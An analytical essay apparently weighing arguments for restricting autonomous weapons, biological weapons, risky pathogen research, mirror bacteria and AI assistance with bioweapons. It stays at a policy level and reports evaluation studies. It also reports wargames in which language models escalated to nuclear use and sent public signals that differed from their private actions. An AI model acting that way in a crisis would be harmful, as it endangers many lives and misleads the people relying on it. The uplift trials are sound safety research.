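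These figures assume that the victims can't defend themselves. Altmann and Sauer list jammers, lasers, nets and trained hunting birds as possible defences, and think it is unclear how the contest between drones and countermeasures will turn out. Jamming the radio link would not stop a drone that doesn't need one, so autonomy matters more here than it has in the wars so far. The danger is a good reason to restrict small drones designed to kill people, but a weak reason to restrict an automatic gun that protects a ship from missiles, a kind of defence the post treats as uncontroversial.

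### Faster than people can think

If two countries in a severe crisis have swarms of autonomous drones close to each other, the swarm that fires first may destroy the other. Each side's software therefore has to respond to signs of an attack within a split second. Altmann and Sauer argue that a malfunction, a sudden movement or a glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame could then start a battle that neither government ordered. Nobody could test for this, because the outcome depends on how the two sides' secret software interacts.

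Something similar happened on Amazon in 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs kept responding to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million and one of the sellers stepped in. In the stock market crash of 2010, automatic "circuit breakers" suspended trading, but two hostile armies have no institution above them that could halt their systems in the same way.

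Nuclear forces have people who can stop and think before they respond to a warning. During the Cold War, American and Soviet warning systems mistook sunlight on clouds, and in one case a training tape, for nuclear attacks. Missiles take 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers take hours, so officers had time to discover that the alarms were false. An army that wants its weapons to react faster than the enemy's has to give up the time for such checks.

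Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that this danger arises only when both sides have such weapons. They note that armed forces have their own reason to keep humans involved, because autonomous weapons could destroy friendly forces faster than anyone could intervene. Lin-Greenberg's results are also somewhat reassuring. They suggest that governments might be calmer if two swarms destroyed only each other than if the same incident had killed their pilots, provided the fighting stopped before it reached any people.

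The textbook and stock market examples show that programs can interact in ways nobody intended, but not how often two swarms would do so, since no such encounter has taken place. The post for the Future of Life Institute argues that even a small risk would be too much. It cites estimates of a 0.5% to 20% chance of nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades, and assumes that such a war would kill one to seven billion people in its first year. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth, expected deaths would rise by about 500,000 to 150 million, far more than the number of soldiers the weapons might save.

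The calculation is correct, but the rise of a tenth is an assumption. At the low end of the range, a rise of a hundredth would cause 50,000 deaths, about the number of soldiers that the weapons could save according to the post. And if the weapons slightly reduced the chance of nuclear war, perhaps by replacing pilots whose deaths would provoke retaliation, the same calculation would strongly favour them.

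### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested a different kind of automation by having three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 wargames. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

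No model gave in or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. One model that had seemed passive in open-ended games became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, report that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%) and made strategic nuclear threats in 76%. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) instead gives 95% as the share of games with nuclear threats.

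The games had no fast weapons, so they don't test Altmann and Sauer's argument. Panda and Reddie add that the games show how language models behave, not how people would in a crisis. Models learn from published works on nuclear strategy, which cover making threats much more than accepting defeat. They also learn from official statements, which exaggerate how willing governments are to use nuclear weapons.

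The results matter more if governments let models advise them or make decisions for them. Payne cites a 2024 study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That is a reason to keep people in charge of such decisions. But Payne also cites experiments suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they leave humans with less control. Automation might therefore deter some attacks while making it much harder to stop a response to a false alarm.

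### Slowing the machines down

The argument about speed could justify limits much narrower than a complete ban on autonomous weapons. Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement between the leading military powers to keep their swarms apart and rule out autonomous attacks on nuclear weapons. They reject it partly because it would not address the objections about civilians and dignity, and partly because they think the military disadvantage would be too great for any country with the technology to accept.

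Altmann and Sauer recommend a complete ban instead, but that would require the same countries to give up even more. It would also be hard to enforce, because a remotely controlled weapon can look identical to an autonomous one and its owner can change the software within minutes. They suggest sealed recorders that would let investigators check afterwards whether a human had been in control. A promise not to send autonomous weapons against each other's nuclear forces would also have to be verified, but each side would give up less than under a complete ban and would gain a more secure deterrent.

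## Which arguments restricted biological weapons and dangerous pathogen research?

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up its biological weapons, without waiting for any rival to do the same. An international treaty followed in 1972. Since then, most disputes over dangerous germs have been about research, much of it by scientists who want to prevent disease. Some opponents fear that a microbe will escape, which could happen in a single laboratory. Others fear that published results will make attacks easier.

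### A cheap weapon that nobody needed

In 1963 Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist working for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, toured Fort Detrick, the Army's centre for biological weapons. When he asked why the centre made anthrax spores, a colonel told him they would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs. In Statecraft's interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Meselson recalls realising that their low cost was a reason for the United States not to develop them. A rich country is safer if weapons that can destroy cities stay too expensive for almost everyone else, so pioneering a "super cheap strategic weapon" is not in its interest.

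Meselson (1969), in *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, developed a systemic-effects argument about proliferation two months before Nixon's announcement. The argument would apply even if the United States never used germ weapons. He argued that American nuclear forces could already do anything lethal germ weapons could, so the country would lose nothing by giving up the option to use germs first. Its main interest was in keeping other countries from acquiring germ weapons. Even if the new treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded, germs would still give non-nuclear countries another way to threaten cities.

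Officials reached the same conclusion mostly for other reasons. National Security Council staff wrote in an October 1969 summary that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". The weapons took too long to work and would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war, and their effects were hard to predict or confine. Keeping a full capability would have required a larger programme, and the staff called the political consequences unacceptable. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured limiting the programme to defensive research.

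The summary notes that the weapons were fairly cheap and that almost any industrial country could make them, but it does not list preventing their spread among the reasons for giving them up. Nixon did not mention preventing their spread either. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he said that biological weapons could cause global epidemics and damage the health of future generations. This is an argument about harm in each use, since a single attack could be enough to cause such harm.

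Nixon treated chemical weapons differently from biological ones. He promised not to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals first, but kept the right to retaliate with them. The formal order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), ended official use of the joint term "chemical and biological warfare". Although nerve gas is also horrible, the staff could describe a military use for it, and nobody had a comparable plan for anthrax. If Soviet troops attacked with gas, an American gas attack in response would force them to fight in the same cumbersome protective suits as the Americans.

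Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out that Nixon ended the programme just when it "had finally reached fruition" after 25 years. A weapon can work without being useful, so this is consistent with the finding that the weapons had little value. Meselson recalls that Fort Detrick had great trouble persuading any of the armed services to want a biological weapon, because commanders couldn't predict the effects well enough to plan an attack.

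The weapons' low military value explains why Nixon could give them up, but not why he did so in 1969. The National Security Archive attributes the timing to growing public criticism, which the Vietnam War had intensified. Meselson's argument may still have influenced people. He had been giving papers to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and an old friend from Harvard, and he considered the argument unbeatable. But the documents better support a simpler explanation, that the weapons were an embarrassment and the armed forces hardly needed them.

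### Typhoid and botulism

Nixon's announcement did not mention toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Making them still meant growing or harvesting organisms, but toxins cannot reproduce as germs do, and Meselson expected chemists to be able to synthesise some of them within several years. It was therefore unclear whether the new policy covered them. Kissinger gave the president the options of renouncing all toxins, only those extracted from organisms, or none.

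In *What Policy for Toxins?*, Meselson (1970) gave three reasons to renounce all toxin weapons. First, they were less useful than nerve gas for almost every military purpose, partly because a mask alone gave good protection against them. Second, if the United States developed them, poorer countries would want them too. Third, a toxin programme would damage President Nixon's credibility. Meselson quoted a *Washington Post* editorial, which said that Nixon "can scarcely have renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism".

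In February 1970 Nixon renounced all toxin weapons. According to Meselson, Kissinger later told him that only the section about credibility had mattered to the president, and that nobody cared about toxins anyway.

Meselson told this story second-hand, more than fifty years later, and in the interview he misremembers the editorial as contrasting botulism with nerve gas rather than typhoid. But the story is plausible. Nixon had just won praise around the world, and a toxin programme would have made him look like a hypocrite for the sake of weapons with only marginal value. This argument about credibility also depended on a moral one, because Nixon risked looking like a hypocrite only because people thought it was wrong to use disease as a weapon, however the disease was produced. So revulsion at the act probably influenced the decision even if Nixon was thinking about his reputation.

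### A treaty without inspectors

Nixon also endorsed the principles of a British draft treaty, which became the Biological Weapons Convention. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Nearly 190 states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", which was Meselson's position.

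The convention has no system of inspections, but a former Soviet arms negotiator explained to Meselson why such a treaty can still help. When a committee meets to consider a secret weapons programme, someone from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen if other countries find out. Without a treaty, that official would have a weaker case.

The Soviet Union's record shows how little this may achieve. It signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth. Meselson had argued that if the United States held back, advocates of these weapons abroad would lose the excuse that the other side was making them. But Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet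 programme, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

Governments tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks collapsed. Meselson blames the American drug companies' trade association, which assumed that factory visits would harm its members. After the United States had left the talks, he asked Roy Vagelos, the former head of the drug company Merck, about inspections. Vagelos said the industry would welcome them in its factories but not in its research laboratories, because the valuable secrets were in the research and a competitor who copied a manufacturing process could be sued.

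Few countries are known to have built biological arsenals since 1975, which is what Meselson wanted. The treaty's effect is hard to judge, because the military drawbacks that persuaded American officials would also have discouraged other governments. Those drawbacks matter less to a terrorist group, which doesn't need to hold territory or predict casualties.

### The bird-flu papers

The convention allows research for peaceful purposes, even on very dangerous germs. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals usually used to model human flu. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The teams wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily between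 people, and which changes health officials should look for in wild strains.

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave the methods and other important details out of the papers. It was concerned that the full papers would help someone reproduce the viruses. This was an argument about the skill threshold, because publishing the details would lower the skill needed to make the viruses, and nobody could limit the readers to the vast majority who would be harmless.

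Supporters of publication replied that health officials needed the details to interpret samples from infected birds. One possible compromise was to send the full papers only to people with a good reason to see them, but no system for this existed, and export rules and freedom of information laws made it difficult to create one. In March 2012 the board considered revised papers and changed its advice, approving Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Fouchier had by then clarified that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Both papers appeared in full within a few months.

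Flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments, but it lasted about a year. The argument about misuse delayed two papers, which were eventually published in full.

### Putting a number on an accident

Critics then concentrated on accidents. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated how likely one laboratory was to start a pandemic in one year of such work. American records showed four accidental infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years at the second-highest level of biological containment, or about 0.2% a year. Models of flu outbreaks suggested that a single infected worker would have a 5% to 60% chance of starting an epidemic that spread widely. Multiplying the two gives

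0.2% × 5% = 0.01% and 0.2% × 60% ≈ 0.1%

so the risk is between one in 10,000 and about one in 1,000 for each laboratory-year. Ten laboratories working for ten years would have a 1% to 10% chance of causing a pandemic, if their risks were independent.

Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that such a pandemic might kill between two million and 1.4 billion people. If the risk of causing one is one in 1,000 per laboratory-year, the expected toll of each laboratory-year is 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. At one in 10,000, the lower figure would be 200. An expected toll this high is a reason to object to each laboratory's work, however few others do the same. This is therefore an individual-harm argument, even though a laboratory's work will almost certainly harm nobody in a given year.

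Fouchier (2015) replied in *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets* that the records came from the wrong laboratories. The four infections did not involve flu, and none had spread to anyone else. His own staff worked with extra containment, vaccines and antiviral drugs, and would go into quarantine after an accident. After allowing for each precaution, he concluded that an infection would spread beyond the laboratory much less often than once in 33 billion years.

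He was right that an average for other laboratories may overstate the risk at his, but his own figure is hard to believe because it is longer than the age of the universe. Multiplying the failure rates of several precautions gives the right answer only if they fail independently, but a worker who doesn't notice an exposure, or hides it, would receive neither the drugs nor the quarantine. The 1977 flu pandemic also casts doubt on his figure. Its strain was almost identical to strains from the 1950s, and most experts think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

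The dispute was also about benefits. Seasonal flu kills roughly 290,000 to 650,000 people a year. Research that reduced this toll by 1% would save at least 2,900 lives a year, more than the lowest estimates of expected deaths from a single laboratory but far fewer than the highest. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argued that safer studies could provide most of the benefits. They appealed to the Nuremberg Code, a statement of research ethics written after the trials of Nazi doctors, which allows risky experiments on people only if no other method would produce the same good. This argument doesn't depend on the exact risk, because even a small chance of a pandemic is unjustified if a safer experiment would teach us as much.

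### From a pause to an executive order

Three mishaps at American government laboratories in 2014 did more to restrict dangerous pathogen research than any calculation of its risks. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. It also found that it had sent another laboratory a sample of mild bird flu contaminated with H5N1. Workers clearing a storeroom near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox.

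In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. Such work is often called "gain-of-function" research. Officials cited the recent mishaps in the announcement, so they acted mainly on the argument about accidents. The pause affected around 20 projects, some of which the government later exempted. It covered foreign laboratories that relied on American money, but not privately funded research.

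The pause ended in December 2017. After that, a committee at the Department of Health and Human Services had to review any proposal likely to create an enhanced version of a potential pandemic pathogen. The committee reviewed only a handful of proposals over the next few years. Critics complained that it met in secret and that funding agencies referred too few projects to it. A broader policy, published in 2024, would have made researchers and their universities identify risky projects themselves. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

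The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which called for a replacement within 120 days. Until then, the order paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It also ended funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The argument about accidents again had the most influence, because the administration believes that a laboratory leak in Wuhan caused the COVID-19 pandemic, a claim that remains disputed.

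The order defines dangerous research by its possible results, such as making a germ more harmful or helping it resist treatment, when these could have significant consequences for society. That could cover much more than pandemic flu. By July 2025, *Science* reported, the National Institutes of Health had suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. Scientists who study drug resistance often need to work with resistant bacteria, and many of them thought the government was stopping useful work that carried little risk of a pandemic. The September 2025 deadline for a replacement policy passed without one, which left the pause in place longer than planned.

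### A list of viruses

In October 2021 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched DEEP VZN, a $125 million programme to look for unknown viruses in wild animals. Washington State University led it and hoped to find 8,000 to 12,000 new viruses over five years. Researchers would then work out which were most likely to infect people, so that governments could watch for those viruses and prepare vaccines.

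Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, objected that the project would be dangerous if it succeeded. Publishing the genomes of the viruses most capable of causing a pandemic would let anyone with the right training know which ones to make. That danger would remain even if nobody on the project had an accident and almost every reader was a doctor or a vaccine researcher. His objection was therefore purely systemic, unlike the one to the bird-flu experiments.

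Suppose a virus has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic naturally in the next ten years, and that identifying it would halve this chance. Publication would then reduce the risk by half a percentage point. If it also enabled 10,000 people to make the virus, and each had on average a one in two million chance of releasing it, the added risk would cancel the benefit. Nobody can measure a chance that small, so the argument depends heavily on how much identifying the virus would help prevent a pandemic. Sceptics of virus hunting had already argued that it would help very little, because there are far too many animal viruses to predict which will spread, and that the money would be better spent on detecting human outbreaks early.

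Publicly warning about such a danger can also make it worse. Meselson told Statecraft that he had never published an article about how terrible biological weapons were, because it might give somebody the idea. He preferred to write privately to officials. Esvelt had less reason to keep quiet, because the programme planned to publish its results anyway.

USAID ended DEEP VZN in 2023, well before its five years were up. The *BMJ* reported that White House officials and senators had raised concerns about safety. Many of these concerns were about accidents, such as field workers catching a virus while handling bats or samples escaping from a laboratory. USAID attributed the decision to a change in priorities. There is little evidence that Esvelt's argument about misuse decided the matter, although his side got the result it wanted. The decision also ended only one programme, so other virus hunters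 may still publish what they find. However, USAID had funded much of this work, and it closed in July 2025.

### Mirror bacteria

Nobody had made mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary cells, when *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) warned about them. The paper argued that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might not recognise such bacteria, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack them. If so, mirror bacteria could spread through much of the living world, and nobody would be able to remove them.

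The argument against creating mirror bacteria is about harm in each use, because a single release could be enough to cause global harm. Unlike the argument about bird flu, it had no accident rate to draw on, and the 38 scientists who signed it could not say how likely a catastrophe was. They argued that the harm might be irreversible and said they had found no convincing reason to think it impossible. They recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts.

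Several of the signatories had worked towards mirror life themselves. Kate Adamala, the first author, had shared a grant to study how to build a mirror cell but gave up the work. The warning was more credible because these scientists were arguing against their own research.

Some biologists thought the alarm was premature because the signatories themselves estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Others feared that restrictions would spread to mirror-image molecules, which cannot reproduce and may make long-lasting drugs. The signatories wanted research on these molecules to continue. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed which research to restrict, and whether the restrictions should cover building a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machinery a cell uses to make proteins. A mirror ribosome wouldn't be alive and would have other uses,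 but building one would be a large step towards a living mirror cell.

In 2025 a UNESCO advisory committee on bioethics recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms. The recommendation is not binding, and the restraint that followed the warning has been mostly voluntary. It also required little sacrifice, because nobody had made a mirror bacterium, no company depended on one, and chemists could keep making mirror molecules. The agreement will be harder to rely on if the remaining steps become easy enough for a single laboratory to complete, because one laboratory that ignored it could cause the disaster by itself.

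### Checking who orders DNA

Biologists routinely order DNA by sending a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it to them. Most orders are for harmless research, and a ban would stop a huge amount of medical work to prevent a few dangerous purchases. In 2006 a journalist from *The Guardian* exposed a gap in the safeguards by having a short, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a home address.

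Screening DNA orders restricts access instead of the technology. The company compares each order with the sequences of known dangerous germs and toxins. If it finds a match, it checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA, and refuses the order if not. A flu laboratory can still buy flu genes, and most other customers never notice the check. As with the bird-flu papers, the argument for restriction is about the skill needed to make a dangerous pathogen, but a company, unlike a journal, can question the people it supplies.

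Leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen orders. The consortium says its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that does it properly may lose customers to one that doesn't. Many companies have therefore asked governments to make screening compulsory.

The United States came close to requiring screening in 2024, when the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, starting in spring 2025. The government was using its power as a customer, so the rule did not apply to private buyers. Trump's order of May 2025 called for a tougher, enforceable version within 90 days, but the government missed that deadline too, leaving researchers unsure which rules they had to follow. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024,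 and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory in the EU.

Scientists have resisted screening of DNA orders much less than the limits on gain-of-function research. Screening takes an honest customer a little time and perhaps some paperwork, whereas a virologist who loses funding may have to abandon years of work. It also prevents less, because checking orders cannot stop an accident in a laboratory that was entitled to buy the DNA.

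## Does AI make biological attacks easier for unskilled people?

The systemic-effects argument about the skill needed for an attack is that an AI company answers biology questions from millions of people and, unlike a company that sells DNA, knows almost nothing about them. Nearly every answer is harmless, but a few users may want to start an epidemic and have so far lacked the ability.

The argument works only if AI gives people an ability they couldn't get from a search engine or a textbook, and if some of them would use it to attack. Researchers have mostly studied the first condition. They measure *uplift*, which is how much better someone can do a harmful task with AI than with other available tools.

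### Written tests

The cheapest way to test whether AI could help unskilled people is to give a model an exam. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. As long as models did worse than experts, these exams gave developers some reassurance. A high score is harder to interpret because, although it shows that the model knows a lot, experts write the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

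Researchers can address this question more directly by giving the exam to people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with access to AI models to novices with only the internet. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), so chance is a very unlikely explanation. On one virology test, the average score was 28% with AI and 5% without. Novices with AI often scored close to experts or above them.

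This is good evidence that AI helps unskilled people answer hard questions about biology. But the participants worked only on computers and did no lab work, such as keeping a cell culture free of contamination.

### Plans scored by experts

An attack would require many steps in the right order, so developers also ask people to plan a whole project with a model's help. Experts then score the plans. RAND and OpenAI ran early trials of this kind in 2024 and found no significant gain from using a model, but the models of the time were much weaker than today's.

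Later models have done better. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial in which average scores ranged from 27% for the control group to 68% when the model carried out many steps by itself as an agent. Plans made with Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for an older model, Opus 4.6, but a single critical failure could ruin a real attempt.

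In September 2026 Anthropic reported on exercises with a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1. Specialists used a version without safeguards and rated its uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. With this much disagreement, a panel of a few people can't measure uplift very precisely.

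Anthropic also asked some of its own science fellows to try, and reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible. The model tended to start with optimistic plans and correct them once someone objected. People who knew enough to challenge it caught its mistakes, while others left them in their plans. Novices may therefore gain less from the model than trained biologists.

The newest results, published in November 2026, are for Claude Mythos 5.2 and concern teams that included experts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that no team's report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that the same work would take 15 working days without the model. Their estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model, as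 did 14 of 16 in another.

People's guesses about how they would have done without AI are a poor substitute for a comparison group. The graders also have to guess whether a plan would work, since nobody carries it out. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably hasn't crossed Anthropic's next danger threshold, but says the company should make clear what score would have crossed it. He also doubts that these exercises would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it mattered.

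### Novices in a laboratory

The most direct way to test this is to put unskilled people in a laboratory and give half of them AI. Earlier trials were short or had at most ten participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025.

In a study by Active Site, 153 participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt tasks that imitated the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched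 off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

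Other results lean towards a modest benefit from AI. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range is 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect and a small reduction in success.

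These results surprised people who study the subject. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. The median prediction was that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 40% and 30%, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

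The trial could overstate or understate what an unskilled attacker could do with AI. Participants were given a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, and they never had to combine the steps into a complete project. But they could work only during daily four-hour sessions, while a determined person could practise for longer. They also had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and two in five of those with AI never uploaded a photograph for it to examine.

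The trial also tested models that are now out of date. METR, one of whose researchers helped run the trial, notes that four new frontier models came out while it was under way. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR recommends running a new one about every six months and using the results to check whether the cheaper written tests are still informative. In the meantime, a developer could release a model and tighten its safeguards if the next trial's results were worrying. METR acknowledges that this doesn't work for releases that can't be reversed, such as models that anyone can download.

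### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

One explanation for the results is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by doing rather than reading. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching someone do the work taught them more than text did. Aum Shinrikyo's failure to make biological weapons in the early 1990s also gives this view some support, since the Japanese cult had plenty of money and some trained scientists.

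In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, warn against relying on attackers' inexperience for protection. They argue that the simplest route to causing harm requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, since nine of the 153 novices completed all three main tasks within eight weeks, and more than half of those nine did so without AI.

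A second look at the trial's records also weakens the explanation based on tacit knowledge. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines one task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them before doing any work by hand. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) then made the correct product, which seemed to show that most people failed at the hands-on work.

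But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, and only some of those were correct. According to the participants' notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their final attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did. The AI models had often given bad advice on these choices, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

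So a good part of the failure came from the models, and developers can improve a model much faster than a novice can learn hands-on laboratory skills. Those skills still mattered, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. The 29 may also have been more capable than average, so better advice might help the rest less than the 41% success rate among the 29 suggests. Better advice from newer models makes greater uplift likely, but only another laboratory trial could show how much greater. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030.

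*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, RAND, 2025) had gone further and concluded that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The trial makes this hard to believe of typical novices in 2025, but it can't rule out that AI would have enabled an unusually able or persistent novice to succeed.

It also leaves out people who already have some training. A biologist needs help with fewer steps and is more likely to recognise bad advice. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported work on weapons. Anthropic blocked the chats. These cases don't show that any of the scientists meant harm, and the company could report only what it had noticed, but they are a reason to study skilled users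 as well. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials of skilled users now, because experts are harder to recruit than students and success is harder to define when the research is new.

### How many people would try?

Even a precise measurement of uplift wouldn't be enough to predict the number of extra attacks, because that also depends on how many people attempt one. Nobody knows whether the share of AI users who would try is closer to one in a million or one in 10,000. For a service with ten million users, that is the difference between ten people and a thousand.

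Suppose that without AI each attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of causing an epidemic, and that such an epidemic would kill a million people. Suppose also that AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, borrowing the estimate for a typical task in the Active Site trial. The expected number of extra epidemics a year is then

attempts × 1/100,000 × 0.4

| Attempts a year | Epidemics a year without AI | Extra epidemics a year with AI | Expected extra deaths a year |
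|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.00004 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 4,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.4 | 400,000 |

If there were ten attempts a year, someone could reasonably argue that restricting AI would cause more deaths than it prevented, by slowing medical research, but that would be much harder to argue if there were a thousand. The trial's uncertainty matters less than the number of attempts. With a thousand attempts, the trial's range of 0.74 to 2.62 would mean anything from 2,600 fewer deaths a year to 16,200 more, whereas going from ten attempts to a thousand multiplies the expected deaths by 100.

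The last row can't be right, because it implies that individuals would already be causing a deadly epidemic every year without AI. The historical record therefore limits how much harm a small uplift can do. If would-be attackers currently cause a catastrophe once in 200 years, making each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed would add about one every 500 years, regardless of how many attackers there are.

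This is reassuring only if AI doesn't change how many people try. Someone who would once have dismissed an attack as hopeless might attempt one with expert help from AI always available. If attempts rose from ten a year to a thousand, and each was 1.4 times as likely to succeed, expected deaths would rise from 100 a year to 14,000. Laboratory trials can't detect this effect because researchers pay the participants to try.

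The figure of 1.4 could also be too low for a whole attack, because it applies to a single task and an attack would require many. If AI helped that much with each of five independent steps, the chance of completing all five would be about 5.4 times as high. But the steps are unlikely to be independent, since someone who is bad at one will often be bad at the next.

Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters a version of the same question, about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast was 0.3% before the trial's results came out and 0.2% afterwards. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median forecast would be 0.7%. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would thus roughly double the pre-trial forecast. One likely reason the forecast would not rise more is that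 the definition included accidental leaks, which have little to do with unskilled attackers.

### Safeguards before proof

Developers acted before a laboratory trial had shown that AI helps novices. According to *Bioweapons*, an online research report, Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because of concern about biological and chemical weapons. The Active Site trial began in June 2025, the same month OpenAI announced that it expected its next generation of models to reach the "high-risk" level under its own rules.

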